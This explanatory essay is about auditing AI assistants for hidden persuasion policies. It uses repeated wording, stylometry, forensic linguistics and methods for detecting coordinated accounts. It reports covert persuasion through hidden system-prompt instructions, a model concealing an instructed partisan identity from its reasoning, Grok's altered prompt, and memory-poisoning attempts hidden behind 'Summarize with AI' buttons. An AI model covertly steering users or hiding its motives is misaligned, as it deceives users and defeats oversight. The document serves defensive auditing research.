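# Detecting Coordinated Persuasion from Similar Wording Across AI Assistant Conversations

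## What similar wording can and cannot show

An AI assistant is a chatbot that runs on a large language model, a program that learns to write replies from enormous amounts of text. Many people use the same assistant in separate conversations. OpenAI says that more than 1.2 billion people use its assistant, ChatGPT, every week, according to a Bloomberg story relayed by DoNews in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). Each user sees only their own conversations. If whoever controls an assistant secretly tilted its answers toward a party or a product, someone reading several thousand conversations together might easily see a pattern that no single user could.

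A hidden policy is an undisclosed instruction or training goal, set by whoever controls the assistant, that tilts its answers toward some end. One way to look for such a policy is to measure phrasing convergence, meaning wording, framing or recommendations that recur across conversations more often than a stated baseline, which is the similarity expected without a hidden policy. The idea comes from work on propaganda and fake social media accounts, where identical sentences from supposedly unconnected people suggest that somebody gave them a script. Similar wording is much weaker evidence of a hidden policy when it comes from an assistant.

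### Where a tilt can enter

A company that runs an assistant trains one model, whose behavior depends on billions of internal numbers called weights, and runs many copies of it. Two strangers who ask about rent control on the same afternoon get answers from the same weights, usually under the same standing instructions. Their answers differ because of what each person typed, which web pages the assistant fetched and what it had stored about them earlier. The weights, the instructions and each of these other inputs can all slant an answer, but some affect far more people than others.

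A model first learns from a huge body of text, much of it from the web, and a slant in that text can carry over into its answers even if nobody at the AI company wants it to. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, tested this by training an open model, Llama 2, further on news articles scripted by the Chinese state. After only 6,400 articles, its answers to Chinese-language questions about Chinese politics were more favorable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Waight and colleagues believe that state media has so far influenced commercial models indirectly and unintentionally, with governments writing to sway public opinion and developers collecting the results along with the rest of the web.

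In post-training, the later stage of training, the developer rewards or corrects the model until it behaves as an assistant. A developer could deliberately reward a political lean at this stage, but the same process also leaves unintended habits, or training by-products. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) describes a familiar one, sycophancy, in which models trained on human preferences learn to agree with what the user already believes.

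The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that precedes every conversation, usually hidden from the user. It is the easiest place to introduce a slant, since changing it requires no new training. In May 2025, an altered prompt caused Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball. Subtler changes, such as assigning a persona, also work. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that giving a model a persona in the system prompt substantially shifts its starting political stance.

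Many assistants also search the web as they answer, so the slant of the pages they find can affect what they say. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) compared how often seven AI systems cite news outlets with how much traffic those outlets get. When asked in a country's own language, the systems cited that country's state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same share of traffic. A broader comparison in the same study found no significant preference for state media in any system, so a tilt that affects only some users may not show up in an average. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that retrieving pages from state media aimed at foreign audiences made a model's answers differ even more between languages.

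Finally, some assistants keep notes about a user between conversations, and outsiders have tried to add to them. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 distinct attempts by 31 real businesses, in fields such as health and finance, to plant a lasting preference for themselves in assistants' memories using instructions hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. If such attempts succeeded widely, assistants would recommend the same firm to many unconnected users, even though nothing was wrong with the model or its system prompt. This would be covert and coordinated, but it would not be a hidden policy, because the people who control the assistant had no part in it.

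### How far an assistant can move opinion

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three survey experiments on how persuasive AI assistants can be. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, ran them with several universities on 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants first rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100. The treatment group then talked with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a particular stance on one of 707 issues, while the control group had no persuasive conversation. Everyone then rated the opinion again. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings.

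The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by almost 12 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and Grok 3 by 9. In one experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained a month later.

The operator of an assistant controls its post-training and prompts, and both affected how persuasive a model was. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart in persuasive effect, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that ten times as much computing power in training would add about 1.6 points. A prompt that told models to use facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, but it also made the most persuasive models less truthful. GPT-4o's share of accurate claims, for example, fell from 78% to 62%. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point, so an operator bent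 on persuasion would lose little by making the same case to everybody, which would make repeated wording easier to find.

These participants had signed up for a study and spent the whole conversation on a political issue, while ordinary users mostly ask about other things. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something much closer to a hidden policy in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own assistant, let people get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions for eight more. One version had a hidden instruction in its system prompt to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally.

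The concealed instruction moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the group's opinions were spread). A single openly persuasive conversation, which another group had at the end of the study, moved them by 0.36. When the researchers treated one survey item as a ballot proposal, they estimated that the concealed instruction made a difference of 1 percentage point and the open conversation 21, though the 1-point difference could easily have been chance.

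Part of the trouble was that the assistant had few chances to discuss basic income. The topic came up in only about 3.4% of the treated group's conversations, and four in ten of those users never encountered it, even after the researchers had added news stories and suggested topics to create openings. When it came up, the assistant devoted a median of 54 words to it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Rarity is not the full explanation, though, because people whose habits gave the assistant more openings were no more persuaded than the rest.

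A hidden tilt could still do harm. The researchers deliberately kept the instruction restrained and did not train the model to persuade. A one-point shift could matter in a close election, and a widely used assistant would apply it to a very large number of people. However, AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* (2025) found little evidence of malicious persuasion at scale. The experiment suggests that an operator who wants a bigger effect must raise politics more often or argue harder, and either would leave more evidence to find. Even the restrained version led users to rate the assistant as somewhat more biased. Velez and colleagues conclude that outsiders could detect covert persuasion by auditing answers, since it has to appear in what the chatbot writes.

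### One author, many conversations

When two supposedly independent newspapers print the same unusual sentence, it is reasonable to suspect a shared script, because two people writing freely rarely choose the same twenty words. This reasoning doesn't carry over to an assistant's conversations, because they all have the same author. Like one person's letters, they will repeat certain phrases, examples and ways of refusing even if nobody dictated them. Some similarity is therefore normal, and only measurement can establish how much.

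An assistant's answers can also favor one side without repeating any phrase. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, gave models matched requests about opposing political subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, and had another language model judge whether the two answers used the same rhetoric. GPT-5.5 produced a long list of harms when asked to criticize Christianity, but when asked to criticize Islam, it declined to make a blanket attack and offered a narrower, more guarded critique. Either answer is defensible by itself, and the lean is visible only when the two are compared. On a scale where 100% would mean no asymmetry in any pair, GPT-5.5 scored 38%, and the best of the leading models, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47%.

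Someone who finds a suspicious pattern across many conversations can easily confuse three questions: whether the wording changed, whether anyone intended the change, and whether the change persuades people.

Checking whether the wording changed is mostly a matter of counting, and it requires a baseline, such as the assistant's answers to the same questions a month earlier. Phan and colleagues instead use matched requests to compare how the assistant treats opposing sides, which can reveal a lean even if it has been there from the start.

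Intent is much harder to establish, because the same sentence can come from an instruction or from a habit. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning may omit the instruction. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a model simply told to answer as a partisan mentioned this political identity in 18% to 89% of its written reasoning, depending on the case. When also told to conceal the identity, the model never mentioned it, yet the identity influenced its decisions as much as before or more. An intentional policy can also be public. Anthropic announced in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) that its assistant, Claude, should give balanced answers on political topics. If Claude's users keep seeing the same careful both-sides phrasing, it may well come from this deliberate, public policy.

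Whether wording persuades readers is a separate question from whether anyone intended it. In the basic income experiment, the researchers deliberately changed the wording, but opinions barely moved. Conversely, a slant from the training data may persuade readers even though nobody at the company chose it, and readers have no way to discount it for being unintended.

### The likelihood ratio

Similar wording can be overwhelming evidence on the question of change and almost worthless on the question of intent. The likelihood ratio puts numbers on that gap. It is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under another:

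likelihood ratio = P(evidence | hidden policy) ÷ P(evidence | training by-product)

The vertical bar means "if this explanation is true." Multiplying the ratio by the odds before seeing the evidence gives the odds after seeing it, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Someone who thought a by-product 20 times as likely as a hidden policy, then saw evidence with a ratio of 20 in favor of the policy, should end at even odds.

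Take an invented case. An assistant normally uses a certain phrase in 0.5% of its answers. Auditors collect 1,000 answers, so they expect to find it in about 5, and they find it in 40. If nothing had changed and each answer were a separate draw, the chance of 40 or more would be about 5 in 10²³. Compare that with the supposition that the true rate has risen to 4%:

(0.04 ÷ 0.005)⁴⁰ × (0.96 ÷ 0.995)⁹⁶⁰ ≈ 1.6 × 10²¹

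Choosing 4% after seeing the count flatters that supposition a little, but nowhere near enough to matter. "Nothing changed" is finished as an explanation, provided the baseline was right. (It might not be. A news event could have sent users to a subject where the phrase belongs.)

The count is strong evidence that the phrase became more common, but it can't show whether a hidden policy or a by-product caused the rise. If either one raises the phrase's rate to 4% of answers, we should expect about 40 in 1,000 answers to contain it. The observed count is therefore equally probable under both explanations, and the likelihood ratio is 1. Collecting more answers wouldn't help, because 400 in 10,000 would also fit both equally well.

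The direction of the answers looks more promising. Suppose that 36 of the 40 favor one party, the party that the auditors had suspected from the outset. A hidden policy might make 90% of such answers favor that party, whereas a by-product with no political direction would split them evenly. Each of the 36 favorable answers is then 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8 times as probable under the policy, and each of the 4 others 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2 times as probable:

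1.8³⁶ × 0.2⁴ ≈ 2.5 million

Someone who started at 20 to 1 against a hidden policy would now be at more than 120,000 to 1 in favor of it, which looks like proof.

It depends entirely on the multiplication, which is valid only if the answers are independent. But all 40 came from the same model. If training happened to leave that model with a fixed habit of using the phrase in one party's favor, the habit would also make 90% of the answers lean one way, and only the direction would be a matter of chance. There would be a 50% chance that it favored the party the auditors suspected. The evidence would then be half as probable under the by-product explanation as under the hidden policy, so the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. The 40 answers therefore count as a single independent observation, and the person who started at 20 to 1 against a hidden policy is now at 10 to 1 against.

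Even a ratio of 2 may be too high. If the auditors had no party in mind beforehand and would have been just as suspicious of a lean toward the other party, the policy was equally likely to favor either one, and the ratio goes back to 1. If by-products are known to favor the suspected party 80% of the time, the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25.

In a middle case, the 40 answers cover eight topics, with five answers each, and any lean that is only a by-product is independent from topic to topic. If all eight topics lean toward the suspected party, that is like eight coin tosses landing the same way, and the ratio is about 2⁸, or 256. This would be respectable evidence, but the leans of real models may not be independent. Phan and colleagues found the same asymmetry across dozens of polarized topics. They also report that leading models often answer political questions just as a model does when instructed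 to seem neutral while covertly pushing a partisan view. If a single tendency of the model causes the lean on all eight topics, they count as only one toss, and the ratio falls back to 2.

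## Identifying authors by their wording, in court and in language models

Forensic linguists, who analyze language as evidence in legal cases, often have to decide whether two supposedly independent documents have a common origin. Their methods are the obvious ones to apply to an assistant's conversations. Some work well there, but the best-known argument depends on a fact about human memory.

### Shared strings of words

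In *Author Identification, Idiolect and Linguistic Uniqueness*, Coulthard (2004) starts from the idea that everyone has an idiolect, a personal version of their language, and that even one person describing the same events twice will choose different words. The more wording two texts share, the more likely it is that one derives from the other or both from a third. The length of a shared string matters because people build sentences partly from ready-made chunks, such as "if I could," and partly word by word. Two people may easily use the same chunk, but a longer string contains more free choices, so they are less likely to make all of them alike.

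Coulthard's example comes from Robert Brown's appeal in 2003. Brown said that the police had turned his yes-or-no answers into a flowing statement and had made up the record of an interview afterwards. Both documents contained the sentence "I asked her if I could carry her bags." Coulthard searched Google for its first two words, then its first three, and so on:

| Words in the search | Last word added | Results |
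|---|---|---|
| 2 | asked | 2,170,000 |
| 3 | her | 284,000 |
| 4 | if | 86,000 |
| 5 | I | 10,400 |
| 6 | could | 7,770 |
| 7 | carry | 7 |
| 8 | her | 4 |
| 9 | bags | 0 |

Adding "could" barely lowers the count, since it completes a common chunk, but "carry" cuts it by a factor of about a thousand.

A rare string shared by two texts suggests a common origin but doesn't show what that origin was, as an earlier case illustrates. After the killing of Carl Bridgewater, a 13-year-old newspaper boy, in 1978, a jury convicted four men solely on the confession of one of them, Patrick Molloy. Molloy said that officers had abused him and that one had stood behind him, telling him what to say. To support the confession, the police produced a handwritten record of an interview they said took place immediately before it. Molloy said that the interview had never happened and that officers had made up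 the record from his confession.

Molloy's confession and the interview record matched almost sentence by sentence. In both, the other men "all looked shocked and were shouting at each other," and Molloy "was appalled and felt sick." Every word of the confession also appeared in the interview record. The defense argued that the match proved forgery, while the prosecution argued that Molloy had given the same reliable account twice.

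Coulthard answered the prosecution with evidence of how little exact wording people remember. In one experiment, people recalled at best 5% of the wording of a five-minute conversation they had just taken part in. In another, most people could repeat no more than 30 to 40% of a 24-word utterance. Coulthard also looked for questions that fitted badly, because officers working backwards from a confession would have had to invent questions for answers they already had. Just after Molloy describes the men shouting, the officer asks, "Who said what?" Asking what they were shouting would have been more natural, unless the writer already knew that the next answer began "I heard Jimmy say." No court ruled on this reasoning, because the Crown conceded the appeal in 1997 after document and handwriting analysts found new evidence.

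The argument from memory fails for an assistant, which can give two strangers the same long sentence without a script. Coulthard's search for remarks that don't fit the conversation is more promising. Grok's remarks about South Africa in conversations about baseball were odd in the same way as the officer's question. They made little sense as replies, but much more once people knew about the altered prompt. However, an assistant can also make out-of-place remarks as an unintended result of its training.

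### Counting ordinary words

Stylometry, the measurement of writing habits, can identify an author even when two texts have no sentence in common. *Inference in an Authorship Problem* (Mosteller and Wallace, 1963) applied it to the Federalist Papers, essays published anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution. Historians disagreed about whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison had written 12 of them. The two men wrote very similarly, averaging 34.55 and 34.59 words per sentence.

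Words like "war" are poor evidence of authorship because their frequency depends on the subject. Mosteller and Wallace relied mainly on function words, such as "by," "to" and "upon," which hold sentences together whatever the topic. Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words, Madison about once in six thousand. A 2,000-word essay should therefore contain about six if Hamilton wrote it and a third of one, on average, if Madison did. Suppose that it contains none. If each man used the word at a constant rate, the likelihood ratio in Madison's favor is

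P(no "upon" | Madison) ÷ P(no "upon" | Hamilton) = e^(−1/3) ÷ e^(−6) ≈ 290

Mosteller and Wallace combined such ratios for 30 words. On 98 papers and extracts whose authors were known, their more cautious model identified the correct author every time. It also attributed all 12 disputed essays to Madison. After corrections, the weakest odds in Madison's favor were 80 to 1 for No. 55 and 800 to 1 for No. 56.

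The more cautious model allowed an author's rate for a word to vary from one essay to another. In No. 39, which Madison certainly wrote, the word "according" gave odds of about 13,600 to 1 in his favor if rates were constant, but only about 12 to 1 if they varied. A writer who has used a word once in an essay may be more likely to use it again, so the repetitions are not separate pieces of evidence. Mosteller and Wallace also warned of "outrageous events" that their model left out, such as Madison heavily revising essays that Hamilton had drafted, or a blunder in the calculations. Because of these possibilities, they thought that odds of even thousands to one might be a bit extreme.

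Function words help identify authors because they depend little on topic, but this also makes them a poor guide to a hidden policy. An instruction to favor a party or a product would mostly affect the topical words that Mosteller and Wallace excluded. For example, an assistant could recommend a sponsor in every answer and still use "upon" as often as before.

### Telling language models apart

Language models have recognizable habits too. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek and collected 11,000 answers from each. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, on 10,000 answers per model and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model for 97.1% of the test answers, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

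To find out which features mattered, the researchers altered the answers and trained new classifiers on the altered versions. Accuracy was still 88.9% when the words of each answer were in random order, so the classifiers could usually identify the model from vocabulary alone. ChatGPT favored "certainly" and "such as," while Claude favored "according to" and "based on." Accuracy was 91.4% when another model paraphrased the answers and 91.8% when it translated them into Chinese, so the models evidently differ in what they include as well as in how they phrase it. Only summarizing each answer in a paragraph lowered accuracy sharply, to 58.1%.

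*Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) confirms these habits but finds them less stable than one might infer from the 97.1%. The researchers trained the same kind of classifier on an old version of each of five model families. It named the right family for 99.6% of answers from those versions on familiar kinds of text. Its accuracy fell to 72.0% on later versions, and to 65.3% when those versions wrote unfamiliar kinds of text. The researchers' own method, which compares how probable each word is for each family, reached 84.3% and 74.3% on the two tests with later versions.

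In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) used a simpler classifier to tell eight models apart. It identified the right model for 81% of the original answers. Accuracy fell to 56%, still far above the 12.5% expected from guessing, after another model had paraphrased the answers in full and the researchers had removed punctuation, formatting and the opening and closing words. The task made an even larger difference, with accuracy at 95% when the models argued a case or gave advice and 36% when they rewrote text they had been given. An assistant also has the most room to follow a hidden policy when it gives advice, so auditors would have to look for one where the model's ordinary wording is most distinctive.

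Models can also pick up habits from each other. Sun and colleagues trained two different models, Llama and Gemma, on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier could tell the two apart 96.5% of the time before this training, but only 59.8% of the time afterwards, close to the 50% expected from guessing. So if two companies' assistants use the same odd phrase, they may have learned it from the same data without anyone coordinating them.

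### Finding when the writing changed

The same measurements, taken over time, can show when an account's writing changed. *Detecting Changed-Hands Online Review Accounts* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for catching people who buy a reviewer's trusted account and fill it with fake reviews. The method compares batches of an account's reviews on features such as vocabulary, punctuation and sentence length to find a point where later batches stop resembling earlier ones. One person's reviews also vary, so for each account the method keeps only the features that follow the overall pattern. The researchers had no confirmed sales to learn from, so they made 350 test accounts for each of two review collections by joining two people's histories, and added 350 unaltered accounts for comparison.

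In *Stylometric Detection of AI-Generated Text in Twitter Timelines*, Kumarage, Garland and colleagues (2023) looked for the point at which a language model takes over a person's account. They built timelines of 25 tweets, some by people and the rest by a model. An algorithm searched for an abrupt change in each feature, such as word count or use of commas, and the method then chose the tweet where the most features changed. It found the exact switch in 82% of timelines and came within two tweets in 89%. But the models were GPT-2 and others of that era, and the method assumed that each timeline had only one switch. *Segmenting Human-LLM Co-authored Text via Change Point Detection* (2026) extends the idea to single documents with human and machine passages, and proves limits on the size of the method's errors.

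The equivalent for an assistant would be to track its wording month by month. *Writing in Symbiosis* (2025) tracked human authors this way, looking for breaks in monthly and quarterly averages around the arrival of language models. It also measured how much each author had changed, because an average can hide authors changing in different directions. An assistant's average could similarly hide a change confined to one topic or one group of users.

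A gradual change is harder to detect. Modarres and colleagues trained two models on mathematics problems and then applied the resulting adjustment at increasing strengths. The stronger the adjustment, the easier it was to tell a model from its original. But each version of one model, Llama, was almost indistinguishable from the version just before it. Auditors who compare this week's answers only with last week's could therefore miss a tilt that an operator introduced gradually, so they need to keep old answers. Comparing answers over time also can't reveal a policy that was in place from the first day.

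### What style reveals about a named assistant

Stylometry can establish which model wrote a text and roughly when that model's style shifted. The model's identity is rarely in doubt when the text comes from a named assistant, except where a company might be quietly serving a different model from the one it advertises. The date of a shift is more useful because auditors can check it against announced updates, but it doesn't explain why the style changed.

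Ko and colleagues' results show that identifying a model reveals little about its instructions. When they combined a persona in the system prompt with unfamiliar kinds of text, the classifier trained using Sun and colleagues' approach still identified the correct model family 95.0% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 72.0% on new model versions, with the instructions and kinds of text unchanged. An upgrade can apparently change a model's style more than new instructions do. Auditors who see a sudden shift in style should therefore suspect an upgrade first, and they need tests designed specifically to detect an altered system prompt.

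### Error rates and reference populations

American courts have been wary of linguists who identify authors. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court proposed that judges ask whether a method has been tested and peer-reviewed, how often it errs and whether scientists in the field accept it. The legal scholars Peter Tiersma and Lawrence Solan argued in 2002 that many methods of identifying authors fail these criteria. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) still lists error rates among the factors courts consider.

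Coulthard replied that his methods meet the *Daubert* criteria, though he conceded that the one on error rates is perhaps the hardest to meet. He knew of no errors in plagiarism cases, where analysts tend to be cautious, and challenged other researchers to measure how often a short shared string misleads. This reply is weak because an analyst in a real dispute may never learn the truth. *Daubert* doesn't bind British courts, which judge the expert rather than the method. Even so, Brown's barrister called Coulthard's demonstration with Google whimsical and left it out. The judges accepted Coulthard's other linguistic evidence and granted the appeal.

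Some linguists also doubt the underlying theory. Johnson and Wright, in *Identifying idiolect in forensic authorship attribution*, report growing concern that idiolect is too hard to demonstrate and too abstract to be of practical use. *Who Wrote This?* defends the methods on more practical grounds, arguing that analysts can test them on texts whose authors they already know and publish the error rates. This is far easier with language models, because researchers can generate as many texts of known origin as they like. But a method may not have a single error rate. In Ko and colleagues' tests, the same classifier was wrong 0.4% of the time under familiar conditions and 35% of the time when both the model version and the kind of text were new.

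Linguists also need a reference population, the body of writing that shows how common a feature is among people who might have written the text. The choice of population was disputed in the case of the Unabomber, who sent bombs through the American mail between 1978 and 1995. The FBI pointed to words that his 35,000-word manifesto shared with documents from the suspect's cabin. A linguist for the defense objected that anybody might use those words, and picked out 12 words and phrases, including "clearly" and "moreover," as ones that would appear in any argument. The FBI then searched the web and found about 3 million documents that contained at least one of the 12. Only 69 contained them all, and all 69 were copies of the manifesto. The reply was effective, but the comparison was not wholly fair, since few web pages are long enough to have had the same chance as the manifesto of containing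 all 12.

Coulthard's Google counts have a similar weakness. They measure how rare a sentence is on the web, but the court needed to know how often people say it when they tell the police about offering to carry a woman's bags. He also points out that linguists usually choose among fewer than a dozen suspects, so they don't need to compare a text with everyone's writing. That works only if the real author is one of the suspects. When Sun and colleagues trained a classifier without Grok's answers and tested it on them, it attributed 82.8% to ChatGPT.

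For an assistant suspected of a hidden policy, the right reference population is the answers the same version of the same model would give the same users without the policy, not human writing or other companies' models. The company can produce those answers by rerunning the model with the suspected instruction removed, but outsiders usually have to estimate them.

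## Scripted newspapers in China and coordinated accounts on social media

Two newspapers that print the same article on the same day may have bought it from the same news agency. In China, the government also writes articles and orders newspapers to run them. Waight, Yuan and colleagues (2025) call these articles scripted propaganda in *The decade-long growth of government-authored news media in China under Xi Jinping*. They identified the scripts from the text that newspapers had in common, which is one of the clearest cases of repeated wording revealing central direction.

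### Finding scripts in 46 newspapers

The Stanford research center SCCEI summarizes the study's method in *Speaking with One Voice*. The researchers collected more than 11 million articles that 46 party and commercial newspapers published between 2012 and 2022. They looked for articles that appeared on the same day and shared much of their text. Exact matching would have missed many scripts, because newspapers often adapt them slightly. The researchers then kept only groups of near-copies that appeared in at least 10 of the newspapers, because a central order goes to many editors at once.

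How strongly a group of 10 newspapers suggests coordination depends on how often editors would choose the same article anyway. If each of the 46 newspapers independently has a 5% chance of reprinting a particular agency report, the chance that 10 or more print it is about 1 in 13,000. If each newspaper's chance is 20%, the chance of 10 or more rises to 44%, so such a group is very weak evidence of coordination.

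The researchers therefore needed a baseline for innocent sharing. Newspapers commonly get weather and soccer reports from agencies, and propaganda departments have little reason to dictate them. These reports rarely appeared in 10 newspapers on the same day, which suggests that ordinary syndication seldom puts the same article in that many newspapers at once.

Finally, the researchers compared their results with more than 1,000 leaked propaganda directives, in which officials tell the press what to print and what to leave out. Text alone doesn't show whether editors ran an article under orders or by choice. Xinhua, the state news agency, writes many of the scripts, but editors can also use its reports voluntarily. If newspapers were told in a leaked directive to run a certain Xinhua article, there is much less doubt about why they all ran it.

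The directives came from China Digital Times (2013), a website that publishes leaked censorship instructions and warns that their dates and wording may be inexact. Nobody knows how many others never leaked. Some directives also leave no shared text to find. One from February 2013 told Beijing's media not to report on broken glass at the Mao memorial on Tiananmen Square. If every newspaper obeys an order like that, none of them publishes an article on the subject, and a search for repeated articles will miss the coordination. An instruction that made an assistant avoid a subject would be just as hard to find this way.

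### How common the scripts were

On 90% of days, the vast majority of party newspapers carried at least one script. Over the decade, the scripts' share of those newspapers' front pages rose from about 5% to about 20%. Their share of all articles rose only from 6.1% to 7.8%, by SCCEI's figures, so the main change was in how prominently they appeared. Newspapers also made fewer and fewer changes to the text.

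Waight and colleagues report that scripts can make up 30% of the articles in major newspapers on sensitive days, while SCCEI's summary puts the share above 50% in party newspapers during events such as party congresses. The researchers' own figure is safer to use. The summary also gives two versions of the rise in commercial newspapers over the decade, from 2% to 4% and from 4% to 6%, so it establishes only that a few percent of their articles were scripts.

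The share also depended heavily on the subject. Scripts made up 40.6% of articles on diplomacy, 19.9% on national politics and ideology, and 4.1% on people's livelihoods. The figure for diplomacy may include some voluntary copying, since local newspapers seldom have reporters abroad and might have used Xinhua's text without an order. The method also picked out a factual article from May 2012 about heavy rain and the response to it. Nothing in the article looked like propaganda, but it is more persuasive evidence of scripting because ordinary weather reports rarely spread so widely.

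Scripts made up the largest share of coverage when newspapers had little else to print. The researchers also examined 1.07 million articles from 708 newspapers from the first months of COVID-19. Early in the outbreak, fewer than 50 articles a day mentioned the disease, and nearly all of them were scripts. After the lockdown of Wuhan, 10,000 to 15,000 articles a day mentioned it, and a much larger share of them was independent reporting. In later work, Waight and colleagues found that scripted articles can also influence language models that learn from them.

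### Linking accounts that pose as strangers

Fake accounts on social media pose a similar problem. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" for accounts that work together to mislead people, with fake accounts central to the operation. Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from coordinated behavior, which means only that users act in exceptionally similar ways, in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*. Researchers can measure similarity fairly easily from public posts, but they usually have more trouble judging from those posts whether the accounts are authentic.

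*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) describes a general way to measure the similarity. The method assumes that genuine users are somewhat independent of each other, so a surprising lack of independence is evidence of coordination. The analyst first guesses what a campaign would do, such as push the same web pages, and then records the traces this would leave, which can be links, hashtags, images, posting times or usernames.

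The analyst then connects each account to its traces and gives rare traces more weight, because it isn't suspicious if thousands of people mention the same celebrity. The analyst next compares every pair of accounts, links those with similar traces directly to each other, and removes weak links. The accounts that remain connected form clusters, which a person should inspect.

Take four invented accounts in a collection of 1,000. Account A shared a popular election story and two obscure web pages, P and Q. B shared Q and another obscure page, R. C shared the election story, R and a page called S, while D shared the election story and a page called T. Across the whole collection, 500 accounts shared the election story, but only 5 shared each obscure page. One common formula for the weight of a trace is

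weight = ln(all accounts ÷ accounts that shared the trace)

The election story gets a weight of ln(1,000 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.69, and each obscure page gets ln(1,000 ÷ 5) ≈ 5.30. Cosine similarity then compares two accounts' lists of weights. It equals 1 if the lists are the same and 0 if the accounts have no traces in common. To calculate it, add up the squared weights of the shared traces and divide by the "lengths" of the two lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of all its squared weights. A and B share only page Q, so their similarity is

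5.30² ÷ (√(0.69² + 5.30² + 5.30²) × √(5.30² + 5.30²)) ≈ 0.50

The table compares this with the score they would get if every trace had the same weight:

| Pair | What they share | Similarity with equal weights | Similarity with rare traces weighted more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Page Q | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| B and C | Page R | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| A and C | Election story | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| A and D | Election story | 0.41 | 0.01 |
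| C and D | Election story | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| B and D | Nothing | 0 | 0 |

With equal weights, A appears as close to D as to B. With the rare pages weighted more, only two links pass a cutoff of, say, 0.3, and they join A, B and C into a cluster. B connects A and C, which have nothing in common except a story that half the collection shared. Indirect connections like this help to find a campaign whose members each do a different part of the work, but they also allow one mistaken link to add an innocent account to a cluster. A real analysis needs more evidence per account than this example has. When Pacheco and colleagues studied images from the 2019 Hong Kong protests, they excluded accounts that had posted fewer than five images.

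Timing can make a common action stronger evidence of coordination. Many unconnected people may share the same link within a week, but *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) cites the argument that they are unlikely to do so repeatedly within a short time of each other. To find groups that spread propaganda against the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue organization in the Syrian civil war, Pacheco and colleagues linked accounts that had retweeted the same tweet within 10 seconds of its appearance.

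Some of their most convincing cases involved Twitter usernames, which one account could take after another gave them up. In March 2017, 23 accounts took the same username within five days, nearly two years after an offensive tweet about President Obama had put it in the news. Another six accounts passed seven usernames among themselves, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, and tried to collect political donations from both sides. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for this, which makes it better evidence of coordination than similar wording usually is.

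### Campaigns that never repeat themselves

Many methods for finding coordinated accounts look for something the accounts repeat. A campaign can now use a language model to word the same message differently in every post, so researchers need to know which methods still work. This is hard to test on real platforms because nobody can be sure which accounts belong to a campaign.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, avoided the problem by creating their own campaigns. They collected 1.07 million messages sent between March and August 2025 from 195 public Telegram channels, which broadcast to subscribers. The channels covered the conflicts between Israel, Gaza and Iran. The researchers then added invented channels to their copy of the data, without posting anything on Telegram. Each invented channel imitated the voice of a real one and published ten ordinary posts a day, plus either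 one or four promoting a fictional story, such as a claim that a relief group was diverting aid convoys.

An open language model, Qwen2.5-72B, wrote the posts. The researchers made three versions of each of 20 kinds of campaign, which differed in size, timing, language and whether the channels copied a text or reworded it. The table shows the chance that a detector rated a randomly chosen campaign channel as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1.

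| What the detector looks for | When it did well | When it did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text within an hour | Channels copied a text: 1.00 | Each channel reworded it: 0.36–0.53 |
| Posts in the same two-minute periods | Channels posted within five minutes: 0.95–0.97 | Posts were spread over six hours: 0.42–0.54 |
| The same link within an hour | Posts included a shared link: 1.00 | Posts had no shared link: no useful signal |
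| Similar words within six hours | Reworded stories with distinctive names: 0.86–0.93 | Only five channels took part: 0.63 |
| Similar meaning within six hours | Four campaign posts a day: 1.00 | One vague post a day, in each channel's own voice: 0.87 |

An operator can easily evade the first three detectors by rewording the posts, spreading them out and omitting the link. Disguising the posts' meaning is harder, and the last detector relied on meaning. It used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The embeddings covered both English and Russian, and the detector found campaigns that mixed the two languages as easily as campaigns in one.

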